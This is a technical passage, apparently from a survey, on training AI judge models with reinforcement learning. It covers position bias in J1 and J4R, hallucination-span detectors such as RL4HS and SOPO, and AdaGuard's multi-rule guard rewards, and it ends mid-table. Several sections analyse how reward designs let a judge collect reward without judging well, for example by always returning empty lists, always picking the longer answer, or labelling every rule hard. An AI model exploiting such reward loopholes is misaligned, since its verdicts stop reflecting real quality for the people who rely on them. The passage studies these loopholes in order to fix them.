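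The same calculation for the 8-billion-parameter version gives a rise from 56.5% to 60.4%. A weak judge can apparently learn something about what people like from synthetic pairs, while a strong one has little left to learn from them. People's choices are also inconsistent, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

A developer can instead train on recorded human preferences, as Huang, He and colleagues at Alibaba did in *Think-J* (2025). They first fine-tuned their judge on 707 examples, then trained it on one of two public preference datasets. The Qwen2.5-7B judge scored 85.3% on RewardBench, a general test for judges, after training on HelpSteer2-Preference and 82.0% after training on HH-RLHF. The gap was similar for a Llama model. Human labels therefore also vary in quality, and a developer can't assume that every set is good enough.

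Huang and colleagues also wanted the judge to learn how much better the preferred answer was, which it can't learn from a label that only identifies the better answer. Their judge rates the strength of its preference from 1 to 3, and part of the reward depends on how this rating compares with a reference rating. They kept the scale short because the model tended to drift towards extreme scores during training.

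### Position bias and the consistency reward

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. The usual test is to show it each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, which researchers call a verdict flip. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Whitehouse and colleagues started from flipped on 44.1% of the pairs in the objective part of PPE, compared with the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

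J1's prompt includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision, but this isn't enough. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore included both orders of every pair in the training data, so that A and B are correct equally often. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, so the habit gives it neither an advantage nor a disadvantage over guessing.

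The consistency reward discourages this habit. Both orders of a pair go into the same training batch, and the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it gets both right, so always picking the first answer now earns 0. The table extends the comparison to two other judges that ignore quality. The last row assumes that length is unrelated to quality.

| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
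| Always the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| A coin toss for each verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always the longer answer | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, a judge that can't tell which answer is better earns more from the consistency reward by applying an arbitrary rule about the answers' content than by guessing. The reward removes position bias but may introduce another bias.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the training methods on their 8-billion-parameter judge. The figures are percentages of pairs in PPE's objective part.

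| Training | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order per pair | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders barely helped by itself. Adding the consistency reward cut the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order by 8.1 points. The share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both orders rose by 3.3 points. Accuracy in the original order fell slightly, so the judge became more consistent without becoming better at telling good answers from bad.

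JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one right answer and one wrong answer in each pair. The consistency reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%. Some position bias remained, and it may have changed direction. The untrained model scored 67.4% in the original order and 42.3% with the answers swapped, while the judge trained with the consistency reward scored 52.3% and 64.6%.

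### Scoring each answer alone

A judge that sees only one answer at a time can't have position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore also trained a pointwise J1, which reads a question and one answer and gives a score from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1. Training such a judge would normally require a reference score for every answer, and people find it much harder to agree on a score than on a preference.

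Pairs of answers are enough to train the judge to score each answer separately. A program compares the two scores and gives the judge a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score, whether the scores are 7.5 and 6 or 9.1 and 9.0. Because the reward depends only on the ranking, it doesn't tie a score of 8 to any particular level of quality. In practice, J1 gives most answers scores between 8 and 10.

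Scores that cluster together lead to ties, which replace verdicts that change when the answers swap places as the main weakness. The table gives results, in percent, for the objective part of PPE. The multitask version of J1 was trained on both kinds of judging and can do either.

| Judge | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pairwise: flips | Pointwise: right | Pointwise: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
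| J1, Llama 70B | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| J1, Qwen 32B | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| J1, Qwen 32B, multitask | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Pointwise judging scores higher in every row under this strict measure. The ranking reverses if the pairwise judge needs to be right in only one order. The Llama pairwise judge then scores 72.9%, compared with 65.0% for the Llama pointwise judge. Much of that gap comes from counting every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random would raise the pointwise judge's score to about 72%.

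Averaging several scores works better than tossing a coin. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores for each answer, the pointwise Llama judge improved from 65.0% to 74.8%. A majority vote over 32 verdicts improved the pairwise judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%. A developer who can draw many samples may therefore prefer pointwise judging, while pairwise judging does better with a single sample.

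Training on both tasks also helped. When comparing pairs, the multitask Qwen judge reached 76.8% in the original order, against 74.6% for the version trained only on pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the two tasks complement each other, since direct comparison reveals differences that are hard to see in one answer alone.

### Changes to the reward that made little difference

Whitehouse and colleagues tried several other rewards on the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. Rewarding only correct verdicts gave an average of 61.8% across the five benchmarks. Adding a format reward for the reasoning tags did not improve the average, which was 61.0%. With a penalty for wrong verdicts, the average was 60.4%.

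The penalty result indicates how much these scores vary by chance. In standard GRPO, rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect as 1 and 0, so the penalty should have changed nothing. Yet the average fell by 1.4 points, and FollowBenchEval fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. Unless the training program treated unreadable verdicts differently in the two runs, most of this must be random variation. The 0.8-point drop with the format reward is then too small to show that the reward did harm.

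The prompt also made little difference. When told to plan its evaluation first, the judge averaged 62.1%, compared with 61.8% under the standard prompt. Asking for scores along with the verdict did not help either.

### J1 against offline training and larger models

EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from an overlapping group of researchers, allows an unusually fair comparison with J1 because it learned from the same synthetic pairs. Its training used two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed collection of better and worse outputs instead of fresh rollouts.

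Whitehouse and colleagues report these scores in percent. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair only if the judge is right in both orders.

| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained as a judge | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 70B | 67.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1, Llama 70B | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
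| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 66.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| J1, Qwen 32B, multitask | 71.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 72.3 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

At 70 billion parameters, J1 beats EvalPlanner on four of the five benchmarks. Its 1.7-point lead on PPE is the most convincing because that benchmark has almost 23,000 pairs. Its 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to 12 pairs out of 350. The gap on PPE is wider at 8 billion parameters, where J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner scored 54.3%, below the 55.6% of the model it started from.

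DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training as a judge, beat the 70-billion-parameter J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench, with a lead of 8.9 points on JudgeBench. The multitask Qwen version of J1 beat DeepSeek-R1 on every benchmark except PPE, where it scored half a point lower. But Qwen3-32B already beat DeepSeek-R1 on JudgeBench before J1's training, which added only 0.6 points there, so starting with a model that reasons well improved that score more than training it to judge did.

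Reasoning before the verdict seems worthwhile. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs to output only a number for each answer. J1 did better than this model on four of the five benchmarks and by 2.6 points on average.

### J4R: both orders in one group

The consistency reward can't help a judge whose position bias is complete. If the judge always picks the first answer, it earns 0 every time, so its groups provide no training signal. Ordinary GRPO fails on such a judge too, because its rollouts are all right in one order and all wrong in the other.

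Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, address this by changing how GRPO calculates the advantage. They first tested 11 existing judges at Salesforce and found that flips became more common as the questions became harder. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders of a pair as versions of one problem. Half the rollouts in a group see one order and half see the other. The advantage then has two terms:

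advantage = (reward − mean over both orders) / standard deviation over both orders + (reward − mean for this order) / standard deviation for this order

For the judge that always picks the first answer, the second term is zero, but the first term is +1 for every rollout when the better answer comes first and −1 for every rollout when it comes second. Training therefore makes "A" more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. The judge can reduce its errors only by using the content of the answers.

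To see how the terms combine, suppose a less extreme judge chooses the better answer in all four rollouts where it appears first, but in only one of the four where it appears second.

| Rollouts | Ordinary GRPO, one group per order | EIS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer first, right (4) | 0 | +0.77 |
| Better answer second, right (1) | +1.73 | +2.51 |
| Better answer second, wrong (3) | −0.58 | −1.87 |

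Each rollout updates the model's behaviour for the order in which its prompt listed the two answers. This matters because swapping the answers changes the correct letter.

Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to judge, and trained it further on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to logic and mathematics questions, with 16 rollouts for each order of the answers. They also built ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that covers mathematics, specialist knowledge, questions with several steps and everyday reasoning. The first two columns below give their results on this set in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming every verdict was readable, and counts each flipped pair as half right because the judge got one order right.

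| Training | Same answer chosen in both orders | Right in both orders | Average accuracy over the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| SFT on a larger model's judgments | 57.1 | 33.0 | 54.4 |
| DPO on a larger model's judgments | 69.7 | 38.8 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 75.5 | 41.3 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate inputs | 78.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| EIS-GRPO without the second term | 68.6 | 38.0 | 53.7 |
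| EIS-GRPO | 80.5 | 45.0 | 54.8 |

EIS-GRPO produced the most consistent judge and took half as long to train as GRPO with both orders as separate inputs. The judge trained without the second term hardly differed from the untrained one.

In the last column, all seven judges are right only 53% to 55% of the time when they see a pair once, and differences this small could be due to chance with this many pairs. The highest share right in both orders, 45.0%, is below the 50% that a judge would get by always choosing the longer answer if length were unrelated to correctness. Scores on JudgeBench are higher, but the pattern is similar. EIS-GRPO raised the share right in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%, while average accuracy rose only from about 65% to 66%.

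How much this helps depends on how an operator uses the judge. An operator who asks for one verdict per pair, with the answers in random order, gains almost nothing. One who asks for a verdict in each order and discards contradictory verdicts keeps 81% of JudgeBench pairs instead of 69%, and about 70% of the kept verdicts are right in either case.

Majority voting helps more. When Xu and colleagues took the majority verdict from 30 samples of their judge, it was correct in both answer orders on 64.9% of JudgeBench pairs. This used about as much computing power as one verdict from RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge that scored 54.3%.

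Training only on questions with a right answer also lowered accuracy on HHH, a test of judging helpfulness and safety, from 83.3% to 77.8%. A second version, which started from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 72.4% to 76.5% on the same test. A model with no previous training as a judge seems to benefit from almost any such training, while one already trained as a judge can lose some of its earlier ability.

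### Learning from the reasons people give

J1 and J4R base the reward only on the verdict, so they do not train the judge on why one answer is better, even when annotators wrote down their reasons.

Hong and colleagues do use the annotators' reasons, by training the judge to imitate a copy of itself that has read them. To see what the judge learns this way, they examined 102 of its judgments and had GPT-5.5 mark the passages where the judge names and defines its criteria. These passages contained 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between the two copies' predictions. Reading the annotator's reason therefore has an unusually large effect on the judge's choice of criteria.

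Reading the annotator's comment can make the judge more or less certain about which criterion to name. In a judgment about an explanation of computer code, the judge was undecided between several criteria. The annotator had written that the better answer "correctly includes" something, and the copy of the judge that read this comment put 97% of its probability on the word "Correctness". In a judgment about a story, the judge gave originality a probability of 83%. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the copy that read the comment spread its probability over several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

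Hong and colleagues suspected that the judge learns more when the informed copy considers several suitable words, because imitating it may then teach the judge the idea behind them. When the copy is almost certain of one word, the judge may instead learn to repeat that word. For each judgment, they therefore ranked the tokens by how much more certain the informed copy was than the judge, and excluded the top 70% from training.

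On the 30-billion-parameter model, the method's average advantage over GRPO-style training comes entirely from this selection. Imitating every token averaged 80.2%, no better than the 80.3% from GRPO-style training, while imitating only the selected tokens averaged 82.5%. A random selection of the same size scored 79.6%, and excluding the opposite end of the ranking scored 79.2%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, imitating every token beat GRPO-style training, 77.7% to 76.1%, and the selection raised the score to 79.0%.

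The experiments support the choice of tokens better than they support the explanation for it. Judges trained with the selection use a wider range of criteria, which fits the idea that they have learned more than a few stock words. But the method depends on annotators who name what decided their choice, because a note that one answer is "more helpful" gives the informed copy little information.

Hong and colleagues also had their judges pick the best of eight creative-writing answers through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with a fixed reference answer. Winners chosen by the GRPO-style judge beat the reference 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the judge trained to imitate every token and 63.2% for the judge trained on selected tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the reasons at all.

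## RL4HS and SOPO: finding unsupported passages when most text is sound

J1 and J4R pick the better of two answers but don't identify the words that make the other one worse. An editor correcting a machine-written summary needs to know which passages to fix. A judge for this job reads a source text and an answer based on it, then copies out every passage that the source doesn't support. Researchers call an unsupported passage a hallucination and the marked text a span. If the source supports the whole answer, the judge should return an empty list.

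Most of this work uses the dataset from *RAGTruth* (2024). Human annotators marked the unsupported passages in answers that language models had written for three tasks: summarizing documents, answering questions from retrieved passages, and turning structured data into prose. One data record, for a restaurant in Santa Barbara, lists outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi and takeout, and categorizes the business under event planning, but doesn't mention catering. A model wrote in its article that the restaurant offers "outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi, takeout options, and catering services". The judge should return a list with one entry, "catering services".

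### Scoring a partial match

A judge often finds the right place but copies a few words too many or too few. Span-level F1 gives partial credit for such near misses by applying the F1 formula to characters instead of whole outputs. Precision is the share of the characters the judge listed that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the characters the annotators marked that the judge also listed. Spaces count, so "catering services" has 17 characters.

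| Judge's list | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "catering services" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "catering" | 100% | 47% | 0.64 |
| "takeout options, and catering services" | 45% | 100% | 0.62 |
| The whole sentence (85 characters) | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| "free Wi-Fi" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The program locates each entry by searching for it in the answer, so the judge has to copy the passage word for word. Including extra text lowers the score most when the error is very short. If the only mistake in an answer is the digit in "5 kilometres", a judge that lists the whole phrase scores 0.15.

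### Why an empty list is the safer bet

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, used this score as a GRPO reward. Their judge, RL4HS, dates from October 2025 and has versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A rollout earns 1 if its list and the annotators' list are both empty, and the span F1 otherwise. Reporting any span in a sound answer therefore earns 0, as does reporting none in a faulty answer.

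A full reward is much easier to get on a sound answer, where the judge only has to list nothing. On a faulty one it has to find every unsupported passage and copy each one exactly. Suppose the judge puts the probability of an error at e, and that its reports score f on average when there is one. Reporting then pays e × f on average, and an empty list pays 1 − e. Reporting is the better choice only if

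e > 1 / (1 + f)

With f at 0.4, the threshold is 71%, so a judge that is 65% sure of an error does better to return an empty list. The threshold falls to 56% when f is 0.8, and to 50% only when the judge marks every passage perfectly. The incentive to return an empty list is therefore strongest for a judge that is bad at locating errors, and a judge that rarely reports errors gets little practice at locating them.

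The test score doesn't have this bias toward empty lists. It pools the characters of all the answers in a task, so a correct empty list adds nothing, although a false report still lowers precision. In the test set that Su and colleagues used, 65% of the answers contain no marked passage. A judge that always returned an empty list would get an average reward of 0.65 on that set but a test score of zero. The test score, pooled F1, is twice the overlap between listed and marked characters, divided by the total of the two. Adding a passage therefore raises it whenever the chance that the passage is unsupported exceeds half the current F1, which is 30% for a judge scoring 0.6.

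An empty list is a valid verdict that the program can score, and it is often correct, so counting unusable outputs would not reveal the problem. Scoring sound and faulty answers separately does, and it can also expose the opposite fault. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged a span F1 of only 0.13 on texts with no errors when prompted to answer without reasoning, because it often flagged sound passages. With reasoning, it averaged 0.67.

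### Halving the advantages on sound answers

The 71% threshold applies to a judge that maximises its average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which weakens the preference for empty lists without removing it. Suppose a sound answer and a faulty answer look equally suspicious to the judge, and on each, four of eight rollouts return an empty list and four report something. On the sound answer, the empty lists score 1 and the reports score 0, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If two of the reports on the faulty answer score 0.8 and the other two miss the passage, the two good reports get +1.73, while the misses and the empty lists all get −0.58.

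| Verdict | Sound answer | Faulty answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list, GRPO | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.21 |
| Report, GRPO | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| Empty list, sound answers halved | +0.50 | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| Report, sound answers halved | −0.50 | +0.58 | +0.04 |

The judge can't tell the two answers apart, so it learns from the average, which favours the empty list under GRPO. The break-even probability in this example is 63%.

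Su and colleagues point out that lowering the reward for a correct empty list below 1 has no effect under GRPO. Rewards on a sound answer take only two values, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change, as it did with the format weight. Their method, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), makes its adjustment after the division, multiplying every advantage on a sound answer by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data. In the example, this lowers the break-even probability to 46%.

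CAPO in effect counts each sound example half as much. Su and colleagues had already corrected for one label being more common than the other. About 45% of their training answers contain an error, and they gave these extra weight so that faulty and sound answers counted equally. Equal numbers of each label were enough for Zhou and colleagues' hospital notes, where every correct label earned the same reward. Here, rewards are harder to earn on faulty answers, so the faulty class needs more than half the weight.

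### What RL4HS learned

To check for the bias before any training, Su and colleagues sampled verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter model and calculated the advantages GRPO would assign. On all three tasks, empty lists had a higher average advantage than lists that reported unsupported passages. One of the tasks was turning data into prose, where 69% of the training answers contain an error, so an abundance of sound answers can't fully explain the bias. During GRPO training, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell. Recall held steady with CAPO.

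The table gives averages over the three tasks, in percent.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 26.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| SFT, 7B | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO, 7B | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| RL4HS (CAPO), 7B | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| SFT, 14B | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| RL4HS (CAPO), 14B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3, prompt only | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |

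GRPO's lead over supervised training comes almost entirely from precision, and its weakness is recall. CAPO's recall is 4 points higher than GRPO's, but its precision is 2 points lower. Nearly all of the average improvement comes from turning data into prose, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. F1 fell from 51.2 to 50.9 on summaries and rose by 1.4 points on question answering, less than the standard deviation of either method's score. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, find more of the unsupported text than any of the trained judges, but their precision is low because they also list a great deal that the annotators left unmarked.

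Reasoning didn't help the untrained 7-billion-parameter model when it had one attempt. But when Su and colleagues took up to 100 samples and kept the best, the results were much better with reasoning than without. The model could already produce good judgments, so GRPO had something to reinforce.

The quality of the trained reasoning is harder to judge. On the restaurant article, RL4HS returns "catering services" where the untrained model returned nothing, and Su and colleagues present this example as evidence of a systematic check against the source. But the printed reasoning only calls the phrase inconsistent and suspects a typo or misinterpretation, without stating that the record has no entry for catering. The span reward, like RSafe's reward, doesn't check the reasoning.

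### Changing the reward instead

Su and colleagues also tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, so that lowering the reward for a correct empty list would have an effect. If that reward is γ, the break-even probability becomes γ / (γ + f). With f at 0.4, it is 71% for γ = 1, 56% for γ = 0.5 and 20% for γ = 0.1. The trained judges moved in the direction the formula predicts.

| Reward for a correct empty list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
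|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

They conclude that rescaling the reward can't fix the problem. That seems too strong, since the middle setting beat standard GRPO by half a point and they tried only three values. CAPO was still 1.2 points better.

Another approach is to train only on faulty text. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro inserted an error into each correct model answer and marked the faulty passages in each wrong one. The reward multiplies the average overlap with the reference passages by exp(−(n − m)²/m), where n is the number of passages the judge lists and m is the number in the reference. A judge that finds the one real error and adds one false alarm therefore keeps only 37% of the credit. An empty list always earns zero. Because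 the formula divides by m, it is undefined for a sound answer, so the judge can't learn from this reward when to list nothing.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the asymmetry by judging one claim at a time. The judge labels each claim faithful or hallucinated, and a correct label earns a reward of 1 in both cases, so the break-even probability is 50%. A second reward goes to explanations that lead a weaker model to the right label. This design locates errors less precisely, because someone has to divide the answer into claims first and the judge doesn't mark which words are wrong.

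### SOPO: hints during training

Dong, Bai and colleagues at Patsnap argue in *SOPO* (2026) that the span reward has a deeper fault, because one number has to cover whether a passage begins and ends in the right place, whether the list is complete, and whether the judge has its facts right. In the restaurant article, a judge that lists only "catering" cuts the passage short and earns 0.64. A judge that lists "takeout options, and catering services" wrongly includes the takeout options, which the record confirms, and earns 0.62. The two rewards are nearly equal even though the errors differ, and the judge can't learn from either number what to change.

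SOPO (Socratic Guided Policy Optimization) adds written feedback during training. The judge reasons and gives its list. If the list scores below 0.6, a second model comments 60% of the time. This feedback model has 80 billion parameters, doesn't change during training and can see the annotators' list. It is instructed to name the first faulty step in the judge's reasoning, explain briefly how it departs from the source, and ask a leading question without revealing the answer. For the restaurant, it might ask which line of the record supports each service in the article. The judge then tries again, up to six attempts in total.

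A rollout's reward is the average F1 of its attempts, reduced by 20% for every attempt after the first. A judge that scores 0.8 on its first attempt earns 0.8, but one that scores 0 and then 0.8 averages 0.4 and earns 0.32. Averaging removes the incentive to fail on purpose to get a hint. During testing, the judge works alone and gets one attempt.

Hints also help with groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. On a hard example, every rollout may score zero at first, but some will improve after a hint and others won't. The filter for uninformative groups kept 48% of rollouts under SOPO, compared with 41% under GRPO.

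Dong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method after the same cold start. The columns are in percent, and the last one shows the share of faulty answers for which the judge listed at least one passage, correctly or not.

| Training | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Faulty answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 80.5 |
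| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 81.9 |

These figures pool the three tasks. Pooled the same way, the 7-billion-parameter RL4HS would score 56.9 instead of 55.9. The figures show the drift towards flagging nothing more directly than the RL4HS results do. The GRPO judge returned an empty list for 19.5% of faulty answers, compared with 14% for the supervised judge. CAPO reversed most of that increase but lost precision, and its F1 was only 0.2 points higher than GRPO's.

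SOPO achieved the best F1 because it marked the right words more often when it reported an error. It flagged only slightly more faulty answers than GRPO, which is unsurprising because a correct empty list still earned the full reward. If the task were only to detect whether an answer contains an error, SOPO's F1 would be 84.8%, practically the same as the supervised judge's 84.7%.

Over ten test runs per method, SOPO averaged 63.3, CAPO 59.8 and GRPO 59.5. SOPO's lead over both is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the verdicts. But Dong and colleagues trained each judge only once, so some of the gap could come from chance differences in training. The benefit depended on the judge's starting model. SOPO's lead over GRPO was 3.1 points for the main model, 1.9 for one with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.4 for an older one with 8 billion.

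Comparing kinds of feedback gives some idea of what helps:

| Feedback during training | Span F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and question | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and question, facts revealed | 61.7 |
| Short instruction, such as to check the numbers | 60.8 |
| None (GRPO) | 60.2 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the question. Feedback that revealed the facts raised rewards early in training but produced a judge that did worse on new answers. The feedback model doesn't need to be large, perhaps because it already has the answer. A 4-billion-parameter model, the same size as the judge, still brought the score to 62.2.

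The hardest answers were often those with exactly one unsupported passage, where the judge must flag that passage and nothing else. GRPO averaged 0.559 on these answers and SOPO averaged 0.584. Dong and colleagues report a much larger improvement, from 0.309 to 0.557, on errors that are very short phrases, but that category covers half a percent of the length range, probably about five test answers.

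They also object that CAPO's rescaling stops GRPO's advantages from summing to zero within each group. That would be true if the scaling factor varied between rollouts in a group. But the factor depends on whether the answer is sound, which is the same for the whole group, so the advantages still sum to zero.

SOPO's training took 19% more computation than GRPO's, mostly for the feedback model. The finished judge wrote 40% fewer tokens per answer, so if it has many answers to check, it soon saves more computation than the extra training used.

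### Where supervised training stayed ahead

Reinforcement learning doesn't outperform other methods on every task. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge at Huawei from Qwen3-4B. It labels the whole answer as hallucinated or not and lists the hallucinated passages. The judge earns 1 point for a valid format, plus the span F1 if its label is also right. Every valid output gets the same format point, so if two empty lists count as a perfect match, this reward has the same bias towards listing no passages as RL4HS's.

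The judge trained on summaries and question answering but not on turning data into prose. The figures are span F1 in percent.

| Training | Summaries | Question answering | Data to prose (new task) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| SFT | 45.9 | 61.3 | 30.1 | 44.6 |
| GRPO, reward for the label only | 48.5 | 48.7 | 39.3 | 44.4 |
| GRPO, reward for label and passages | 52.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 | 50.4 |

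Supervised training scored 7.6 points higher than GRPO on question answering. The GRPO judge missed more of the faulty answers, but that explains only part of the gap. It labelled 65.0% of them as hallucinated, compared with 69.4% for the supervised judge, and the two had almost the same precision. The rest of the gap must come from the GRPO judge marking the wrong words more often.

Other experiments don't settle whether question answering generally favours supervised training. RL4HS scored 56.4 on this task and its supervised counterpart 51.3, while Dong and colleagues' GRPO and supervised judges scored almost the same, at 59.3 and 59.5. The highest score in their comparison, 64.4, came from LettuceDetect-Large, a supervised detector that writes no reasoning. RL4HS's version of the test set has only 160 faulty answers for this task, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

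On the new task, the results reversed. Supervised training made the judge worse than the untrained model, while GRPO improved it by 9 points. Su and colleagues found something similar when they trained RL4HS on two tasks and tested it on the third. This model still beat the larger general-purpose Qwen reasoning models, though not the version trained on all three tasks.

A supervised judge can handle unfamiliar material if someone creates suitable training data. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at known positions into correct answers about code, software tool output and structured documents, so they had exact labels without annotators marking each passage. On answers from coding agents, their fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter detector reached a span F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the best prompted language model and 0.17 for LettuceDetect-Large.

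## AdaGuard: keeping several rewards from drowning each other

RL4HS and SOPO can mark several passages in one answer, but a single score covers all of them. In *AdaGuard*, published in October 2026, Melissa Kazemi Rad, Sihui Dai and colleagues at the American bank Capital One train a guard model of the same name to give a separate verdict on each of several safety rules. The operator supplies the rules with the text at run time, and the model decides for each rule whether to reason before giving its verdict. Training has to combine three rewards in one update.

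AdaGuard's prompt tells the judge to consider the user's turns in a conversation, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the model only as a filter on user inputs, not on chatbot replies. They did this even with Safe-RLHF, a dataset that RSafe's developers used for judging replies. The instructions for generating training data do allow for replies, so the method isn't limited to user messages. The same reward problem arises for any judge that returns several labels at once, such as one for each turn.

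### Rules, modes and difficulty labels

Suppose a user asks for a convincing text message from a bank for a novel, and the operator's list bans help with fraud, medical advice and hate speech. In its automatic mode, the judge first describes what the user wants, then rates each rule's difficulty "High" or "Low". It might rate the fraud rule "High", explain what the rule covers and apply it to the request, then rate the other two "Low" and write only "Compliance" for each. In a second mode the judge reasons about every rule, and in a third it reasons about none.

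The main model started from Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google. Supervised training used 13,008 texts and GRPO used 3,500 harder ones, with about six rules per text on average and 16 rollouts per group. Language models wrote the rules and the reference verdicts. To label difficulty, three models each judged every text-rule pair 32 times without reasoning. A pair counts as hard if any model gave its majority verdict less than 85% of the time.

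### The three rewards

The format reward is +1 when the output has a readable verdict for every rule, in the right order and without extra text. It falls steeply as verdicts go missing. With five rules, leaving out the last verdict lowers it from +1 to 0.25. Output that the program can't parse scores −1.5, as does output with more than 500 characters of extra text.

The correctness reward gives +1 for a right verdict, −0.5 for a wrong one without reasoning and −1 for a wrong one after reasoning. The program averages these scores separately over the rules the text breaks and the rules it obeys, then averages the two results. Separate averages matter because the average training text breaks only 18% of its rules. If a text breaks one of six rules and the judge writes "Compliance" for all six without reasoning, a plain average would give it 0.75, while the separate averages give 0.25. A missing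 verdict scores 0, which is higher than the score for a wrong one, so the format reward also has to discourage the judge from skipping rules it is unsure about.

The third reward scores the decision to reason. In automatic mode, each rule contributes one of these scores, and a partial explanation of a rule labelled "High" gets −0.5.

| Judge's difficulty label | Reasoning written | Reference difficulty | Score |
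|---|---|---|---|
| High | Full | Hard or easy | +1 |
| High | None | Hard or easy | −1 |
| Low | Some | Hard or easy | −1 |
| Low | None | Easy | +1 |
| Low | None | Hard | −1.5 |

A judge that labels every rule "High" and reasons about all of them gets +1 every time, because the reward penalizes too little reasoning but not unnecessary reasoning. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids this problem by giving a reward of 1 if the decision to reason matches the labelled difficulty and 0 otherwise.

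### Four rollouts, normalized two ways

Ordinary GRPO adds the three rewards and then normalizes the total. AdaGuard instead uses Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales all the advantages in the batch together.

Take a text that obeys four rules, of which one is hard to judge, and four rollouts:

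- A reasons about the hard rule and gets all four verdicts right.
- B also reasons about the hard rule but gets two of the easy ones wrong.
- C labels the hard rule "Low", skips the reasoning and gets that verdict wrong.
- D gives the same verdicts as A but adds 600 characters of commentary at the end.

The table weights the three rewards equally and leaves out the final batch step, along with AdaGuard's adjustments for how useful the reasoning was.

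| Rollout | Format | Correctness | Decision | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.17 | +2.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| C | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.07 | −1.46 |
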